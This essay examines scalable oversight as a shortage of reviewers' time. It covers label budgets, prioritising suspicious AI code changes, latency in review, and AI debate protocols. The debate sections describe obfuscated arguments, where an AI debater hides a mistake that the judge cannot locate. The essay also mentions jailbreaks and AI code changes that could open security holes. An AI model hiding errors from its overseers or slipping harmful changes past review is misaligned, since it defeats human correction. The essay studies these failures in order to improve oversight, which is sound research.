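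In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris argues that people too often picture scalable oversight as a way to judge actions that no human could understand. He accepts that this is part of its value, but considers another situation more central. In that situation, people would understand any one of an AI system's many actions if they investigated for long enough, but they don't have time to investigate them all. An oversight method is then useful if it produces better judgements from the same number of human hours, even if it doesn't raise the accuracy people could reach with unlimited time.

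The idea is older than the post. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) traces it to a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others, which treated scalable oversight as the problem of making good supervision cheaper.

Commenters on the post asked what it means to understand an action. One reply gave the example of an AI system that fixes a bug and submits the new code. The reviewer has to know enough about the program and the purpose of the change to judge how good the change is and whether it does harm, such as opening a security hole, but doesn't have to know the best possible fix.

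### Six minutes for a three-hour job

Suppose a company's AI system writes 100,000 code changes a year, and the company can pay for 10,000 hours of expert review, the work of about five people. That allows six minutes per change. If a sound verdict takes three hours, reviewing every change properly would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 people. These numbers are plausible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that one system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 code changes a week, and notes that this figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviews them.

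Bowman and colleagues' rushed readers had at least a sixth of the time they needed. The company's reviewers have a thirtieth.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 changes contain a serious fault, and three hours of review is always enough to tell whether a change is faulty.

| How the company spends 10,000 hours | Faults caught | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on every change, with 60% of verdicts right | 600 | 39,600 |
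| Three hours each on 3,333 changes chosen at random | about 33 | 0 |
| Three minutes on every change, then three hours each on the 1,666 most suspicious, if these include 800 of the faults | 800 | 0 |
| The same, if faulty changes look just like sound ones | about 17 | 0 |

Rushing through every change catches many faults, but more than 98% of the rejected changes are sound. Checking a random sample lets about 967 faults through, but the company can estimate from it that roughly 1% of the changes are faulty, give or take a third of a percentage point. That may be enough to decide whether to keep using the system. To stop individual faults, the company needs a way to find the suspicious changes.

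This is a serious objection to treating oversight as a shortage of time. Extra hours help only if the overseer knows which outputs would benefit from them. A good programmer might notice within three minutes that a change affects how the program stores passwords, and set it aside for a full review. Someone who lacked the relevant concept might see nothing unusual, like Oscar with his list of twenty measurements, and spend the three hours on something else.

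The AI system can provide some of the clues reviewers need. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI tools for regulated firms, found that reviewers could not safely skip any of a tool's output if the tool gave no sign of its confidence. When tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, reviewers had to check only 49% of the output, and errors stayed within the agreed limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Estimates of the work were too low by a factor of about 2.7 when they assumed that reviewers already knew where the mistakes were.

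Directing overseers' hours to the tasks that most need them may save less time than one would hope. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that learns which tasks an AI system predicts badly and assigns more human labels to them. It needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an even split in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer with data from a real survey. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model chose which labels people should recheck, and it missed some of the errors.

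*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) ranks cases by how much a person's opinion is likely to improve the final decision. A system's uncertainty isn't enough to identify these cases, since the reviewer may be just as unsure. On average, the ranking produced better decisions than two existing ways of choosing when to consult a person, whether people could review 5% or 50% of the cases. But it depends on knowing how people's answers relate to the truth, which is hard to learn for questions that nobody can answer reliably.

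### Fewer and better labels

A company that wants verdicts for training doesn't need one for every output. The model learns what people want from these verdicts, called labels, and can apply it to outputs nobody has checked. Shlegeris therefore asks how many labels very powerful models will need. If they learn from fewer examples, developers might do best to collect far fewer labels and spend much more time on each. In 10,000 hours, they could collect 3,333 three-hour labels instead of 100,000 rushed six-minute ones.

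Mallen and Belrose studied this choice with yes-or-no questions. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, first on labels from a much smaller model, which were often wrong, and then on correct labels. They set imaginary prices of ten cents for each label from the smaller model and a dollar for each correct one, then looked for the best mixture at each budget.

| Budget | Share of cheap labels in the best mixture | Accuracy of the trained model |
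|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a very small budget, the best choice was to buy many cheap labels, which gave the model a rough idea of the task. After that, more cheap labels added little, and correct ones were the better purchase. There was no reason to buy cheap labels when the budget was large.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On exam questions, even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge stored in Llama 3 8B, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge stored in a version almost nine times larger. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted, although its earlier training may have made these questions especially easy. Mallen and Belrose considered this only weak evidence about the effect of size.

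Later work points the same way. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more from each mathematics problem, though the advantage shrank as models grew. Repeating the same problems a moderate number of times also worked well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) describe a form of RLHF that tracks its uncertainty as it collects labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an older method that used 200,000.

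Cheap labels can also have hidden drawbacks. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some labels from a weak supervisor made a stronger model worse, and got better results by using the stronger model's own answers to questions it could probably answer correctly. A hurried reviewer's overall score may mix several qualities, such as whether code is correct and whether it is tidy. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) shows that if developers don't know how much each quality counts toward such a score, it has to offer better value for money to be worth buying.

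These results make Shlegeris's prediction more plausible, but they also weaken the defence of time limits. If developers buy 3,333 labels instead of 100,000, reviewers can spend three hours on each label instead of six minutes. A judge with five minutes would then be a poor model of a reviewer who has all the time the job requires.

The experiments also depend on the assumption that money can buy a correct label. In Mallen and Belrose's study, the dollar paid for an answer that people already knew, and the training mostly helped the model use knowledge it already had. A company whose reviewers lack a concept could pay for thirty hours of review instead of three and still get the same wrong label.

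### Too few verdicts, or verdicts too late

An overseer can be short of time in two ways. Shlegeris distinguishes low throughput, when the budget is too small for enough verdicts of the required quality, from high latency, when each verdict arrives too late. The company could double its throughput by hiring five more reviewers, but every change would still wait at least three hours for a full review.

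Latency matters if an AI agent has to stop work until someone approves its next action. It also matters in training that continually updates a model, because the model's behavior may have changed by the time a label arrives. Shlegeris compares this to searching for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Researchers can find them, but each takes so long that they can't quickly test every new version of the model.

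*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that expert reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week and that each round of corrections adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes months and costs at least ten times as much.

Using labels more efficiently can make the delay worse. Mallen and Belrose asked for correct labels only where the partly trained model was least certain. At the $257 budget, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. But people couldn't start labelling until the first stage of training had finished, and the second stage couldn't start until the labelling was done.

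Throughput may become harder to maintain as AI systems produce more. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time needed to review each one properly, and C the reviewers' total time. Suppose the work V × L grows by 30% a year. Doubling the number of reviewers would then postpone the moment when they fall behind by only

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

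An oversight method that permanently cut the work by 95% would postpone the shortage by about 11 years. To keep up this year, the company in the example needs a method that cuts the review of each change from three hours to six minutes. If the number of changes grew by 30% next year, reviewers would have less than five minutes for each.

Naito's growth rates are assumptions, but some institutions already face sudden increases. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites evidence that when patent examiners have less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, including more invalid ones. So time pressure makes professionals more lenient in their actual work, which is good evidence that experimenters who impose time limits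 are studying a real problem.

### How capable is "not much more capable"?

Shlegeris concedes that his distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions. If assessing one action would use up an AI project's whole budget, it makes no practical difference whether people could have assessed it with unlimited money. His argument is also mainly about early systems that are powerful enough to transform society but not much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that people would fail to recognise with the budget they could afford for one action, but implausible that they would still fail if they spent the project's whole budget on it.

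In late 2026, this premise holds better in some fields than in others. In mathematics, AI systems are no longer just slightly ahead of people, though experts understood several of their proofs within days or weeks. But if an expert needed two weeks to assess each of the company's 100,000 outputs, the company would need eight million hours of expert time.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) considers when people might hand over most safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems. It recommends choosing systems whose quality of thinking is no better than top human experts', partly because less capable systems are easier to oversee on a given task. Such systems might still work more than 30 times faster than a person, so the overseer would mainly be short of time.

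But Redwood Research also expects some of the most important work to be open-ended and conceptually confusing, so people can't check it effectively even when the system is no smarter than they are. Philosophers have debated some of one another's arguments for centuries without agreeing on which are sound. For work like this, more reviewing time may not lead to a reliable verdict, even if systems stay close to human ability.

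### A mistake that neither debater can find

The theory of debate describes the purely quantitative case most exactly. In a reply to Shlegeris, a researcher who helped develop the theory endorsed "the quantitative story" and linked to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). That paper assumes that people can judge any single step of an argument, but that their judgements must be used sparingly.

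One of its examples is an AI system that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each label would be far too expensive. Instead, Alice writes out her full reasoning, including what she predicts a person would say about each passage. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. Even if complete checking would take 10,000 human judgements, this debate takes one. It takes more when people's judgements vary, but the number doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. The honest debater also needs little more computing power than solving the problem would take.

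All this requires reasoning that people could check in full given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same work, considers what happens when they can't. A system may have learned reliable shortcuts that people can't judge. In principle, it could expand each shortcut into steps that people can judge, but the expanded version might be too long even for the system to write out. The debaters would have to expand only the parts they disagreed about, which would make debate vulnerable to a problem called obfuscated arguments.

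An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't show the judge which step is wrong.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe how such arguments appeared when people debated physics questions. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extraordinarily hard. Suppose Alice claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to be able to factor the number to tell reliably which one, for any X Alice might choose. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool anyone, but they couldn't find a general way to distinguish the physics arguments from honest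 ones.

Random checks work only if there are many mistakes. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If 500 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if it would take many mistakes to make its conclusion false, or if they can check enough of it to find a single mistake.

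Obfuscated arguments reintroduce the concept gap. An expert's reason for believing something can be short because it uses the expert's concepts. Without those concepts, the same argument may become enormously long, and the expert may no longer be able to spot a mistake in it because it doesn't follow the way they think. More time then helps the judge very little, since neither debater knows which step the judge should check.

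*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a mistake that she can't find herself, she can't reliably say which estimates are wrong, so on average she gains nothing by lying.

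These rules also exclude some honest arguments. Alice can be sure of winning only if small changes in the probabilities of the parts wouldn't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A program that passes many independent tests could meet this condition, because one doubtful test hardly matters. A proof with 1,000 steps might not, because a small doubt about each step adds up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a reasonable sacrifice for safety, since the rules provide no way to distinguish fragile true arguments from false ones.

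Barnes praised the result but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving said the guarantee depends on the two debaters being similar, and that a much stronger debater could make arguments its opponent couldn't defend against. Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so researchers still know little about how often they would occur in practice.
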